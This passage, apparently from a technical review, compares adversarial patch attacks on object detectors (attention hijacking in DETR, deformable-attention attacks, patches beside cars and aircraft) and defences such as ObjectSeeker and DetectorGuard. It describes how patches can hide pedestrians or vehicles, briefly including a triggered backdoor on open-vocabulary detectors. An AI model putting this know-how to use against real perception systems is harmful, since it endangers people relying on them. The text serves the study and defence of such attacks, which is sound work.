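The attention loss has no term for objects, but at this size it did more damage alone than the detection loss did on all four detectors. The advantage was less reliable for smaller patches. At 48 by 48 pixels, the attention loss alone was no better than the detection loss on either ResNet-50 version, and the best patches reduced mAP to between 9.80 and 34.88.

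Lovisotto and colleagues tested whether the damage came through one position by replacing the feature vector at the patch's target position, one of at least 625, with the one from the clean image and leaving everything else unchanged. For patches made with both the detection and attention losses, mAP recovered from 21.03 to 51.85 on the first version and from 2.07 to 48.85 on the third. Patches made with the detection loss alone kept nearly all of their effect after the same replacement, so the attention loss had concentrated the attack in that single vector.

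The corner patches that Saha and colleagues tailored to single images covered about nine times as large a share of the image, yet YOLOv2 kept almost three quarters of its mAP. The comparison is rough, because those patches were optimised for at most a quarter as many steps and attacked one class at a time, but it suggests that attention can greatly weaken the distance limit. A test on image classifiers supports this. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved a patch from the corner to the centre, the accuracy under attack of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, fell from 49.0 to 31.1 per cent, while that of ViT-B, which is built from attention layers, fell only from 3.1 to 2.4 per cent.

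The DETR experiment does not show that a physical sign could hide pedestrians. The attack was digital and white-box, and each patch had to work on only one image, at one position. Lovisotto and colleagues reported mAP rather than the number of missed objects, but scores near 2 are hard to explain unless many objects were missed, especially since the detection loss was designed to cause misses. They placed the patch in a fixed corner, which kept it away from most objects, but did not exclude images in which it covered part of one.

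### Attention to a few chosen points

Many later detectors in the DETR family, including Deformable DETR and DINO, don't compare every query with every key. In deformable attention, each query picks a few points near or far and reads only those. If $p_q$ is the query's own location, the output of one head is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}\, x(p_q + \Delta p_{qk}).$$

The layer computes the offsets $\Delta p_{qk}$ and the weights $A_{qk}$ from the query's own features, and $K$ is often only 4. If none of the sampled points falls on the patch, the patch has no direct effect on that output, however large its key would have been in an ordinary attention layer.

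Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) tested this on Deformable DETR in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*. An attack modelled on Lovisotto and colleagues' did little damage, even with the largest patch tested, 48 by 48 pixels. Restricting attention therefore reduced the effect of a hijacked key.

One attack targets attention layers that sample points in the image. Its loss function minimises the squared distance between the sampled points and locations the attacker chooses. In one version, a first patch redirects the sampled points to a second patch, whose pattern raises the detection loss. With less than 0.4 per cent of the image altered, average precision (AP) fell to 0.

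Alam and colleagues set no limit on the noise in their patches and describe no clipping, so their result may depend on impossible pixel values, as DPatch's apparent strength did. They also spread the patches over the images without keeping them off the objects. Adding more target patches made the attack stronger, which they attribute to the shorter distance between each position and the nearest target. Evenly spread patches also worked better than randomly placed ones. Distance evidently matters here too, probably because a patch has to alter a query's features before it can change which points the query reads.

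In a second experiment, they attacked a system that uses deformable attention to merge seven camera views of the same scene. Patches in only some of the views disrupted it, and altering 0.1 per cent of the total area reduced a combined score for misses and false detections to 0. So a patch in front of one camera can interfere with detecting people whom other cameras record clearly, though the caveat about pixel values applies here too.

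Normalising the queries and keys is another possible restriction. The softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, but one key can still receive 96 per cent. If every query and key had length 1, and the layer did not rescale their products, all logits would lie between −1 and 1. One key among 850 could then receive at most 0.9 per cent of the attention. However, the detector would also be unable to concentrate on useful positions, and a model that multiplied the products by a large factor would lose the protection. This is arithmetic rather than an experimental result. Lovisotto and colleagues rescaled queries and keys only inside their loss and left the detector unchanged, and Alam and colleagues named constraints on attention as future work.

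### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks confirm that attention is a weak point, but most of them also alter the object. Jayasundara and colleagues changed every pixel of the image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, optimising the changes to scramble the encoder's attention at the objects. This reduced mAP from 42.1 to 0.97 for DETR and from 56.8 to 1.44 for a large version of DINO. Random changes of the same strength reduced it only to 39.9 and 56.2, respectively. The strongest earlier attack in their comparison, from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), reduced it to 4.1 and 7.3. Deformable attention therefore does not protect against attacks in general, even if it limits the effect of one hijacked key.

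Jayasundara and colleagues also provide independent support for the argument about gradients. DETR kept an mAP of 7.96 when they targeted the attention weights after the softmax, compared with 0.97 when they targeted the logits before it. Their comparison with other attacks needs more care. It lists an mAP of 21.0 on DETR for Attention-Fool, the attack of Lovisotto and colleagues, next to a clean score of 42.1, but that figure matches the 2022 result on the least affected of the four versions, where the clean score was 53.00 on a smaller set of images.

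Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, moved the patch back inside the target object's box and aimed it only at the queries there. They observed that attention scores in DETR decrease with distance and that a patch disturbs nearby regions most. They also argued that one patch can hardly attract the queries of both objects and background, because their features differ so much. These findings are consistent with the results of 2022, since a patch tailored to one image and one known detector can exploit weaknesses that do not carry over to others. Wang and colleagues wanted patches that also work on other detectors, and they considered proximity an advantage for that purpose.

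Detectors with attention are not always easier to attack with a patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the detector's output scores. It suppressed 59.1 per cent of detections on the transformer-based YOLOS, compared with 77.5 per cent on YOLOv5 and 89.7 per cent on Faster R-CNN. The attack optimises the patch's position as well as its pattern and size, so these rates do not measure how well it works when the patch is kept off the object.

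The closest experiment on open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects from a text description, is *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025). It made objects disappear from the output of Grounding DINO and GLIP when a trigger was in the image, but only after the attacker had tampered with the model's prompt tuning.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often Deformable DETR, DINO, RT-DETR (a faster variant for real-time use) or an open-vocabulary detector misses objects that the patch does not overlap at all. Physical evidence for long-range hiding through attention still seems to rest on the stop-sign videos of 2020, which used a convolutional detector with a single added block.

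## Defences that mask the patch, 2021 to 2025

Several defences try to black out the patch before the detector processes the image, because removing the patch's pixels works whether they acted through many layers of small filters or through one attention layer. The result depends on where the patch is. Masking a sign on the pavement removes only a piece of pavement and leaves the pedestrian whole. Masking a board held in front of her removes the board's pattern but does not restore the part of her behind it, and a mask that is slightly too large hides more of her.

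In the earlier toy example, even a perfect mask over an adversarial board would leave the detector's confidence in the pedestrian at 0.45. Masking the sign would restore that confidence to between 0.95 and 0.98, depending on how much helpful context the mask also removed.

### Learning which pixels to remove

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, put a second network in front of a trained detector. For an image $x'$ that may contain a patch, this network outputs a mask $g(x')$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the detector $f$ receives the product of the two:

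$$f\big(x' \odot g(x')\big).$$

The training updated only the mask network and kept the detector's weights fixed. It used patches optimised against both networks together, and rewarded masks that blacked out the patch and left the rest of the image unchanged.

In their COCO test, they placed one 80-by-80-pixel patch at a random position in each image. Without the defence, the patch lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 52.3 to 26.1. With the defence, mAP fell only from 52.0 to 46.8. A patch of random noise lowered the defended detector's mAP to 48.5, so about two thirds of the remaining loss probably comes from what the patch covered. Because the positions were random, the results combine patches on objects with patches beside them, as in the Lee–Kolter experiment. The attack ran for at most 30 steps, compared with 1,000 in the tests on DETR, and a longer optimisation might do more damage.

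Chiang and colleagues object that defences such as Grad-defense, which limit a detector's use of context, assume that the patch does not overlap the object. This assumption is a serious weakness when the patch is a sticker on a traffic sign, but it holds by definition when the patch is a sign beside a pedestrian.

### Over, close and far

A learned mask offers no guarantee, since an attacker may find a patch that the mask network fails to recognise. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) built a defence that let them prove, object by object, that no hiding attack of a stated kind would succeed. They define three threat models by the patch's position relative to the object. An over-patch lies entirely over the object. A close-patch is less than eight steps from the object on the defence's feature map, where eight steps correspond to 64 pixels in their 416-pixel images, or about 15 per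 cent of the image's width. A far-patch is anywhere else. In each threat model, the attacker knows the defence completely and may choose any permitted location and any valid pixel values.

These categories do not quite match the distinction between overlapping and non-overlapping patches. If the definitions are taken literally, a patch that covers half of a pedestrian is a close-patch, because it is not totally over her and its distance from her is zero. Only the far-patch results are limited to patches that do not overlap the object.

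Xiang and Mittal count an object as protected if DetectorGuard finds it in the clean image and, under attack, either detects part of it or raises an alert. Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects that they can prove are protected against every patch in the threat model.

### How DetectorGuard reaches a guarantee

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that maps where objects are likely to be. Each feature in the second network depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, and neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most

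$$\left\lceil \frac{32+33-1}{8} \right\rceil = 8$$

features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 on the map. The network slides a window of 8 by 8 features across the map, adds up the evidence for each class and marks the places where the total is high. Before adding, it replaces every negative value with zero. A patch can then erase evidence of a pedestrian but cannot supply evidence against her, which is what the sign in the toy example had to do.

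If the map shows a cluster of high values where the ordinary detector reports no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian unnoticed has to defeat both networks. The proof covers only the second. For each possible patch location, it sets every feature that the patch can reach to zero, as the worst case, and checks whether a large enough cluster remains inside the pedestrian's box. If one remains for every location, no pattern on the patch can hide the pedestrian without an alert. DetectorGuard also raises false alarms. With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, it raised an alert on 4.0 per cent of clean images from Pascal VOC.

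### One image through ObjectSeeker's masks

A year later, *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provided a guarantee without the second network. ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines at equal intervals across the image. For each line, it makes two masked images, one with each side blacked out, for a total of 120. An ordinary detector processes all of them and the original. The lines are always the same, so the defence needs no information about the patch's shape, size or location.

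Suppose the image measures 620 by 620 pixels, with a line every 20 pixels. A pedestrian stands between 300 and 360 pixels from the left edge and between 240 and 420 from the top. A sign of 62 by 62 pixels, 1 per cent of the image, lies to her right, between 460 and 522 pixels from the left edge. Six vertical lines, at 360, 380 and so on up to 460, separate the two. If ObjectSeeker blacks out everything to the right of any of these lines, it removes the whole sign and none of the pedestrian. The detector's input then contains none of the sign's pixels, so if the detector finds her in one of these six images, nothing the attacker prints on the sign can prevent it.

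The attacker can still try to interfere with the last step, in which ObjectSeeker merges the boxes from all the images. To remove duplicates, it deletes a box from a masked image if more than 60 per cent of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. The sign might therefore create a false "person" box in the original that causes the deletion of the good one. Xiang and colleagues prove that this does no harm if

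$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|} > T.$$

Here $b_m$ is the box from the masked image, $b_{gt}$ is the true box, and the vertical bars denote area. $b_m \setminus b_{gt}$ is the part of $b_m$ outside $b_{gt}$, and $T$ is the share of the object that the final output must cover. If $b_m$ fits the pedestrian perfectly, the left side is 0.6, because any box that could delete $b_m$ must itself cover more than 60 per cent of the pedestrian. The main results use $T = 0$, so a box that covers any part of the object is enough. To certify the pedestrian against far patches, the program repeats this check for every far location.

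If the patch is instead at the centre of her body, every vertical line whose mask removes the patch also removes her, because the patch is two pixels wider than she is. The best horizontal lines leave only the top 40 or the bottom 40 of her 180 rows, so the mask removes 140 rows although the patch covers only 62. If the detector recognises a person from the top 40 rows alone, the left side of the formula is about 0.13, which is enough for $T = 0$ but not for a requirement of 20 per cent.

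### Certified recall for each placement

Xiang and colleagues draw the boundaries between placements differently. For them, a patch is an over-patch if any of its pixels lies inside the object's box. It is a far-patch if its distance from the object exceeds 10 per cent of the image's height and width, and a close-patch otherwise, so their close-patches never overlap the object. (If the distance has to be that large in both directions, a sign level with a pedestrian counts as close however far away it is.)

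The table gives certified recall at settings where the detector finds 80 per cent of the objects in clean VOC images and 60 per cent in clean COCO images. YOLOR is a one-stage detector, and Swin is a two-stage detector built on attention layers.

| Certified recall (%) | VOC, far | VOC, close | VOC, over | COCO, far | COCO, close | COCO, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
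| DetectorGuard with Faster R-CNN | 25.7 | 19.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| DetectorGuard with Swin | 31.2 | 23.0 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| ObjectSeeker with YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| ObjectSeeker with Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |

The first two rows come from Xiang and Mittal, who used a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6 per cent of a VOC or COCO image, and tested 500 images from each. The other rows come from Xiang and colleagues, whose patch took up 1 per cent of the image. In the ObjectSeeker rows, the guarantee also covers the class of the detected box, which DetectorGuard cannot guarantee.

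In every row, certified recall is highest for far patches and lowest for patches on the object. For ObjectSeeker with Swin, the gap is 45.5 percentage points on VOC and 23.2 on COCO. With YOLOR, it is 40.9 points on VOC and 26.0 on COCO. For DetectorGuard, it is 17 to 21 points on VOC and 8 to 9 on COCO.

### What the gap measures

This gap in certified recall is only weak evidence that an object is much harder to hide from outside. Xiang and Mittal cite their results to support the claim that distant patches have only a limited effect on a detector, and that claim may well be right for many detectors, but certified recall does little to establish it.

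Certified recall is a lower bound for a defended system. For 68.0 per cent of the VOC objects, no far patch of the stated size can defeat ObjectSeeker with Swin. For the other 32 per cent, there is no proof that such a patch can or cannot hide them. An undefended detector has no certified recall, so the table cannot show how well a far patch would work against one.

The far-patch figures also depend very little on what a patch can do. They are limited by how many objects the second network recognises. In DetectorGuard, the window is eight features wide, and far-patch begins at a distance of eight features. A far patch should therefore never share a window with the object, so its pattern cannot change the map there. This is consistent with a small test in which certified recall for far patches was 27.3 per cent with either one or two patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

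Similarly, ObjectSeeker's lines are about 3 per cent of the image apart and a far patch is more than 10 per cent away from the object, so some mask always removes the whole patch without touching the object. Where certification still fails, the masking has made the detector either miss the object, because half of the scene around it is black, or find it with too little confidence. On VOC, ObjectSeeker ignores boxes from masked images if their confidence is below 0.8.

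When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1 to 10 per cent of the image, certified recall for close and far patches barely changed. They reasonably take this as a sign that the defence confines the patch's effect to its own neighbourhood. But against the undefended YOLOv2, Saha and colleagues' corner patch did far more damage when it was larger, and a measure of how hard the attack is should reflect this effect of patch size.

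The over-patch figures combine several effects. Some objects are so small that the patch can cover them completely, which is a real advantage for the attacker. In VOC, 9.7 per cent of objects are smaller than 1 per cent of the image, and in COCO 47.2 per cent are. Another effect comes from the defence itself, because ObjectSeeker blacks out clean rows along with the patch.

With Swin on VOC, the same patch size and no guarantee for the class, the gap is 20.8 points for DetectorGuard and 43.9 for ObjectSeeker, so it depends largely on the defence. The order of the three placements agrees with the reasons for expecting outside attacks to be harder, but the size of the gap is not a reliable estimate of how much harder they are.

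ObjectSeeker's guarantee does not depend on how far a detector carries information across the image, so it also holds for detectors with attention, where long-distance influence is strongest. The defence reduced accuracy only slightly, with AP on clean VOC images falling from 93.9 to 92.6 for Swin. It takes a lot of computing, although Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images per second with fewer lines, smaller images and eight graphics processors.

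The guarantee has two limits that matter for a sign beside a pedestrian. First, it covers only one patch. When Xiang and colleagues extended the masks to handle two patches of half the size, certified recall with YOLOR on 200 VOC images was 51.7 per cent for far patches, 24.6 per cent for close patches and 5.1 per cent for patches on the object. Second, with $T = 0$, a box around the entire image would count as a detection. A stricter version requires an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, but it works only against far patches. Against those, it certified 48.3 per cent of the VOC objects and 37.8 per cent of the COCO objects with YOLOR.

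### The 2025 re-evaluation

Most defences against patches offer no proof, and the papers proposing them used different test conditions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, including DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. Without a defence, the hiding patches reduced AP for people to 30.74 on average. The weakest defence raised it to 56.23, and the best three, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76. NutNet masks regions that differ statistically from ordinary images, PAD segments the image to find the patch, and NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too long for a moving car.

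Accuracy in locating the patch was a poor predictor of how well a defence restored detection. NAPGuard located patches best by a wide margin, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. In tests with printed patches, PAD often found the patch but also masked people, whom the detector then missed. Researchers must also test every defence against patches optimised to defeat it, and such patches got past several of the defences here.

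In a smaller comparison with patches from a single attack, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP on YOLOv3 of 69.16 with ObjectSeeker, 87.42 with NutNet and 32.20 without a defence. So the systems with a guarantee did worse than the best ones without, at least against a known attack. The result also shows how cautious a certificate is. ObjectSeeker's certified recall for patches on the object was at most 26.9 per cent on VOC, even when the class was not guaranteed, yet it preserved much more than that against an actual patch on people. This comparison is rough because the detectors, images and measures differ.

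The benchmark does not appear to include any non-overlapping patches. Zheng and colleagues describe patch attacks on detectors as placing the patch on an object, and the hiding attacks named in their results all use patches or clothing worn by people. They do not cite DPatch, the Lee–Kolter attack or the corner patches of Saha and colleagues. The scores therefore measure how well a detector can still recognise a person after a defence has dealt with a patch on that person's body.

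A patch beside the person might be easier to defend against. Zheng and colleagues found that larger patches were easier to locate but that AP after the defence was lower, presumably because a larger patch covers more of the person. Outside the person's box, a larger patch should still be easier to locate but would not cover the person, and patches there may need to be large to work at all. However, a mask network trained on patches placed on people may fail to recognise one in the corner of the image.

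## Tests of position, size and distance, 2022 to 2026

A fair test of hiding has to separate the effect of a patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. Lee and Kolter had placed their patch at random and compared the results with those for the clean image. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) also placed the patch anywhere in the image, but they compared each attacked image with a copy that had a plain white square in the same place. They then varied the patch's size and position. Other groups used overhead photographs to compare patches on a vehicle with patches beside it.

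### A white square as the baseline

Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 on COCO images of 416 by 416 pixels and tried to suppress every detection in the image with one universal patch. In preliminary runs, objectness had the largest influence on success, so their loss uses nothing else:

$$\min_P \; \sum_{l=1}^{3} \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d} \mathrm{ReLU}(O_{l,d}).$$

Here $O_{l,d}$ is the raw objectness of box $d$ on grid $l$, $D$ is the number of boxes, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A raw score of zero corresponds to an objectness of 0.5, so boxes that the detector already rejects at that threshold add nothing to the loss. It needs no labels and, unlike Lee and Kolter's loss, does not reward false detections.

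Their attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n_i^{\text{adv}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right),$$

where $n_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the number of objects detected in image $i$ with the adversarial patch, and $n_i^{\text{white}}$ is the number with the white one. Suppose an image shows five people. With a white square over one of them the detector finds four, and with the adversarial patch in the same place it finds one. The image scores 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, whereas a comparison with the clean image would have given 0.8. Other plain colours made no significant difference to the baseline.

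False detections count against the attacker here. If the patch in this example also made the detector report two people who are not there, the total would be three and the score would be only 0.25. The same false boxes would have made the attack look stronger in the mAP scores of 2018 and 2019.

The control removes the effect of covering an object, but not the extra influence that an optimised pattern has when it lies partly on the object, so the experiment does not test non-overlapping patches.

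### A steep rise with size

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested patches from 20 to 140 pixels a side. The attack success rate stayed under 50 per cent for patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels. It exceeded 90 per cent at 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78 per cent of the image, and larger patches added little. They used the 100 by 100 pixel patch in all their later experiments.

This curve is based on only eight test images, so a single image can change the result by up to 12.5 percentage points. The researchers also describe the 90 per cent as a result under ideal conditions, and a patch of the same size did considerably worse when it had to work in many positions. Still, the steep rise agrees with the results for Saha and colleagues' corner patch, which had almost no effect at 50 pixels and a large effect at 100.

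*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports a slower rise on newer detectors. Its attack enlarges the patch only when progress stalls, and succeeds when the image's most confident class has almost disappeared. On YOLOv5, the success rate was 45 to 50 per cent with patches of up to 80 pixels and 65 to 70 per cent with patches of up to 160. On YOLOS, it was already 40 to 42 per cent at 80 pixels but levelled off near 60. The attack tailors each patch to one image and may put it on the object, so its curve and the earlier one measure different tasks. Without the features that steer the patch towards objects, the attack did about as well on YOLOv5, at 78.9 per cent against 77.5, but it could still place the patch on an object.

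### One pixel to the side

In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested a patch optimised at the centre of the image. Its attack success rate was 95 per cent there, but fell to about 18 per cent when they moved it by as little as one pixel.

They do not explain why such a small shift matters. A likely reason is that YOLOv3 halves the resolution of its features five times to reach its coarsest grid. At each halving, the network applies its filters at only every second position, so moving the patch by one pixel changes which of its pixels the filters combine. A patch that has always been in one place can depend on fine patterns that work only in that alignment.

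They then moved the patch to random positions during the optimisation.

| Placement during optimisation | Mean ASR, one position per batch | Mean ASR, a new position for every image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the centre, then shifted in the test | 18.2% | – |
| Within a window that grows from the centre | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Anywhere in the image | 72.1% | 73.5% |

A batch is the group of images, 15 in this case, that the program uses for one step. If the patch is in the same place in all 15, each step improves it for that place alone. If the position varies within the batch, each step is a compromise between several places. The gain was small, however, and may be due partly to chance. The two values, 72.1 and 73.5 per cent, are averages over several runs, but repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 3.75 points.

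Variety costs strength because one set of pixels has to serve every position. If $s(p,l)$ is the success of patch $p$ at location $l$, then

$$\max_p \, \mathbb{E}_l\,[s(p,l)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_l\,\big[\max_p s(p,l)\big].$$

On the right, the attacker may use a different patch at each location, but on the left one patch must work at all of them, so it gives up any detail that helps in one place and harms in another. This compromise works better as soon as the attacker cannot control the position exactly. A specialised patch that scores 95 per cent in one place and 18 in another averages 56.5 per cent, less than the 72.1 per cent of the patch optimised everywhere. Over hundreds of positions, the specialised patch's average would be close to 18 per cent.

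Some of the fall from 95 to 72 per cent may be due to distance, because the centre of a photograph is close to most objects, while random positions include corners far away from them. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of making one patch work in many positions.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also printed their patches, but none lowered an object's confidence below 0.5. They therefore repeated the optimisation with random changes of hue, brightness, contrast and saturation, rotations of up to 15 degrees, and sizes from 60 to 120 pixels. The attack success rate averaged 56.1 per cent with random placement and 35.8 per cent with the growing window. These figures appear to measure digital patches under simulated conditions, because the paper describes runs on COCO images, although it gives the results under a heading about the real world. It does not report how many objects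 a printed patch hid.

### The Lee–Kolter attack from the air

Vehicles look small in drone and satellite images, and a printed patch looks even smaller. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the Lee–Kolter attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox against Faster R-CNN. They fine-tuned the detector on three collections of overhead images, taken by satellite (xView), aircraft (COWC) and a low-flying drone (OATML). As controls, they used patches of random noise in the same sizes.

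| mAP / mean recall | xView | COWC | OATML |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Noise, 160 pixels | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Optimised, 160 pixels | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Noise, 320 pixels | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Optimised, 320 pixels | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

Hartnett and colleagues treat the falling scores as success in digital tests, but recall under attack differed sharply between the drone images and COWC. On the drone images, the large patch reduced mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, while recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still produced good boxes for the vehicles but ranked false boxes above them. Recall here includes boxes with low confidence, so a stricter threshold might have dropped some of the vehicles. On COWC, recall fell to 0.01, compared with 0.38 for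 noise of the same size. This looks much more like hiding, although the measure considers only the 100 most confident boxes in each image, so many false boxes could have pushed real ones off the list.

For the physical test, the researchers hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from an altitude of 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The largest were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a patch hid the Jeep or attracted false boxes.

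A digital patch pasted into the desert footage worked, and close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets produced false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change of scale made the physical test fail. In one example, shrinking a digital patch to 89.5 per cent of its size removed its effect completely. The digital and printed patches also differed greatly in size. At xView's 30 centimetres per pixel, a 160-pixel patch corresponds to a square 48 metres wide, about ten times the length of a car, while the printed sheet was smaller than the Jeep.

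The attack also made little use of random transformations during the optimisation, which Lee and Kolter had considered important. Only one patch was transformed at all, and it varied only in size, between half and twice the original, with no noticeable improvement. Given the one-pixel result, it is not surprising that patches prepared for a single arrangement failed. Lee and Kolter's own patch had worked in front of a webcam, where it filled much more of the view. The desert test is good evidence that their attack fails from the air when used carelessly, but, as Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out that a version designed for aerial use could work.

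### On the roof or around the car

A year earlier, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success with printed patches in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, which compared the two placements on the same cars. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on COWC and photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up. One patch was a rectangle of 1,189 by 841 millimetres for the roof of a car. The other was three strips, each 3,200 by 200 millimetres, laid on the ground along three sides of the car. An attacker could lay the strips in advance and then drive the car into position.

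They optimised both with the method of Thys and colleagues, lowering the highest objectness in the image. For the digital tests, they measured the average relative fall in objectness over all cars,

$$\mathrm{AORR} = \text{average of } \frac{s - \tilde{s}}{s},$$

where $s$ is a car's score without the patch and $\tilde{s}$ its score with the patch. In the printed tests the two conditions came from different video frames, so they divided the mean score with the patch by the mean score without it. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the fall in the last two rows of the table.

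| Fall in objectness, side street | On the roof | Around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, random pattern | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Digital, optimised | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Digital with simulated weather, random pattern | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Digital with simulated weather, optimised | 61.5% | 70.6% |
| Printed, grey car in the sun | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Printed, white car in the sun | 71.5% | 25.2% |

The three strips around the car did better than the roof patch in digital tests but worse in physical ones. Random patterns lowered objectness less around the car than on the roof, so their effect does not explain the strips' digital lead. However, the strips had the advantage of a larger area, 1.9 square metres in total against 1.0 for the roof patch, so the comparison did not test placement alone.

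The results show that a printed patch beside an object can weaken its detection without touching it. In one frame, the strips reduced a car's objectness from 0.914 to 0.288, below the usual threshold of 0.5. But the comparison rests on two cars, both parked in sunlight, with no printed control. The same white car was also used in a second test with a roof patch, filmed by a drone 60 metres above a car park, and its score fell by only 25.4 per cent. The change of scene thus mattered about as much for that car as the change of placement. Du and colleagues did not optimise strips for the car park because the strips would have covered neighbouring cars.

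The roof patch worked almost as well on moving cars as on parked ones, with falls of 65.7 per cent for the grey car and 71.4 per cent for the white one. Du and colleagues report no such test for the strips, which stay behind when the car drives away.

Five years later, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeated the digital part with the same type of detector and added a third design, with strips on only the left and right sides of the car.

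| | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimised | Fall in objectness, random | Fall in objectness, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.01 | 5.98 | 29.1% | 72.6% |
| On three sides | 27.28 | 7.46 | 20.7% | 85.5% |
| On two sides | 39.65 | 10.85 | 15.7% | 67.4% |

Without any patch, mAP was 56.22. The strips on three sides again lowered objectness most, but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more. The random strips halved mAP although they were meant to lie outside the car, so a strange pattern on the ground can disturb this detector even without optimisation.

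Woo and Lee also varied the weight on total variation, the term that favours smooth patterns. For the strips on three sides, objectness fell by 33.2 per cent without the term, by 80.8 per cent at a weight of 1, and by 47.2 per cent at a weight of 40, which made the pattern almost uniform. Smoothing therefore helped on the screen too, although one would expect it to matter mainly for print. Perhaps fine detail is lost when the program shrinks the strips to fit the image, in which case optimising that detail is wasted effort.

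Woo and Lee conclude, as Du and colleagues did, that a printed patch works better on the roof. However, their table of physical results reproduces the numbers of Du and colleagues, whom they cite, so the physical evidence still comes from the one earlier experiment. Even so, Woo and Lee's explanation of the reversal is plausible. A roof patch keeps its position relative to the car in every frame, whereas strips depend on how carefully someone lays them and parks the car, and on the camera's angle.

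### Beside aircraft, on ten detectors

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) made the widest comparison, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. They hid parked aircraft from ten detectors with a square patch, placed either at the centre of each aircraft or just above it in the image, at a distance proportional to the aircraft's height. Their loss was the mean objectness of the detections left after non-maximum suppression. They discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.4 and counted each detector's output on clean images as 100 per cent AP, so a lower AP should reflect missing aircraft more directly than in many earlier papers.

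| AP for aircraft (%) | Noise on the aircraft | Optimised, on the aircraft | Optimised, beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.19 | 6.33 | 20.72 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.09 | 59.24 | 64.50 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.88 | 83.94 | 39.41 |
| YOLOv5s | 95.24 | 63.60 | 60.68 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.37 | 73.53 | 55.21 |
| YOLOv5l | 96.71 | 72.08 | 54.17 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.60 | 73.90 | 62.65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.42 | 32.90 | 30.27 |
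| SSD | 75.72 | 25.14 | 44.62 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.05 | 73.61 | 57.91 |

The letters after YOLOv5 mark versions of increasing size, and SSD is an older one-stage detector. On seven of the ten detectors, the patch beside the aircraft lowered AP more than the patch on it, so an outside patch is not always weaker. The seven include all five versions of YOLOv5, the newest YOLO detectors in the test. Covering the aircraft contributed little to the effect of the patches on it, since noise alone left AP above 94 on every version of YOLO.

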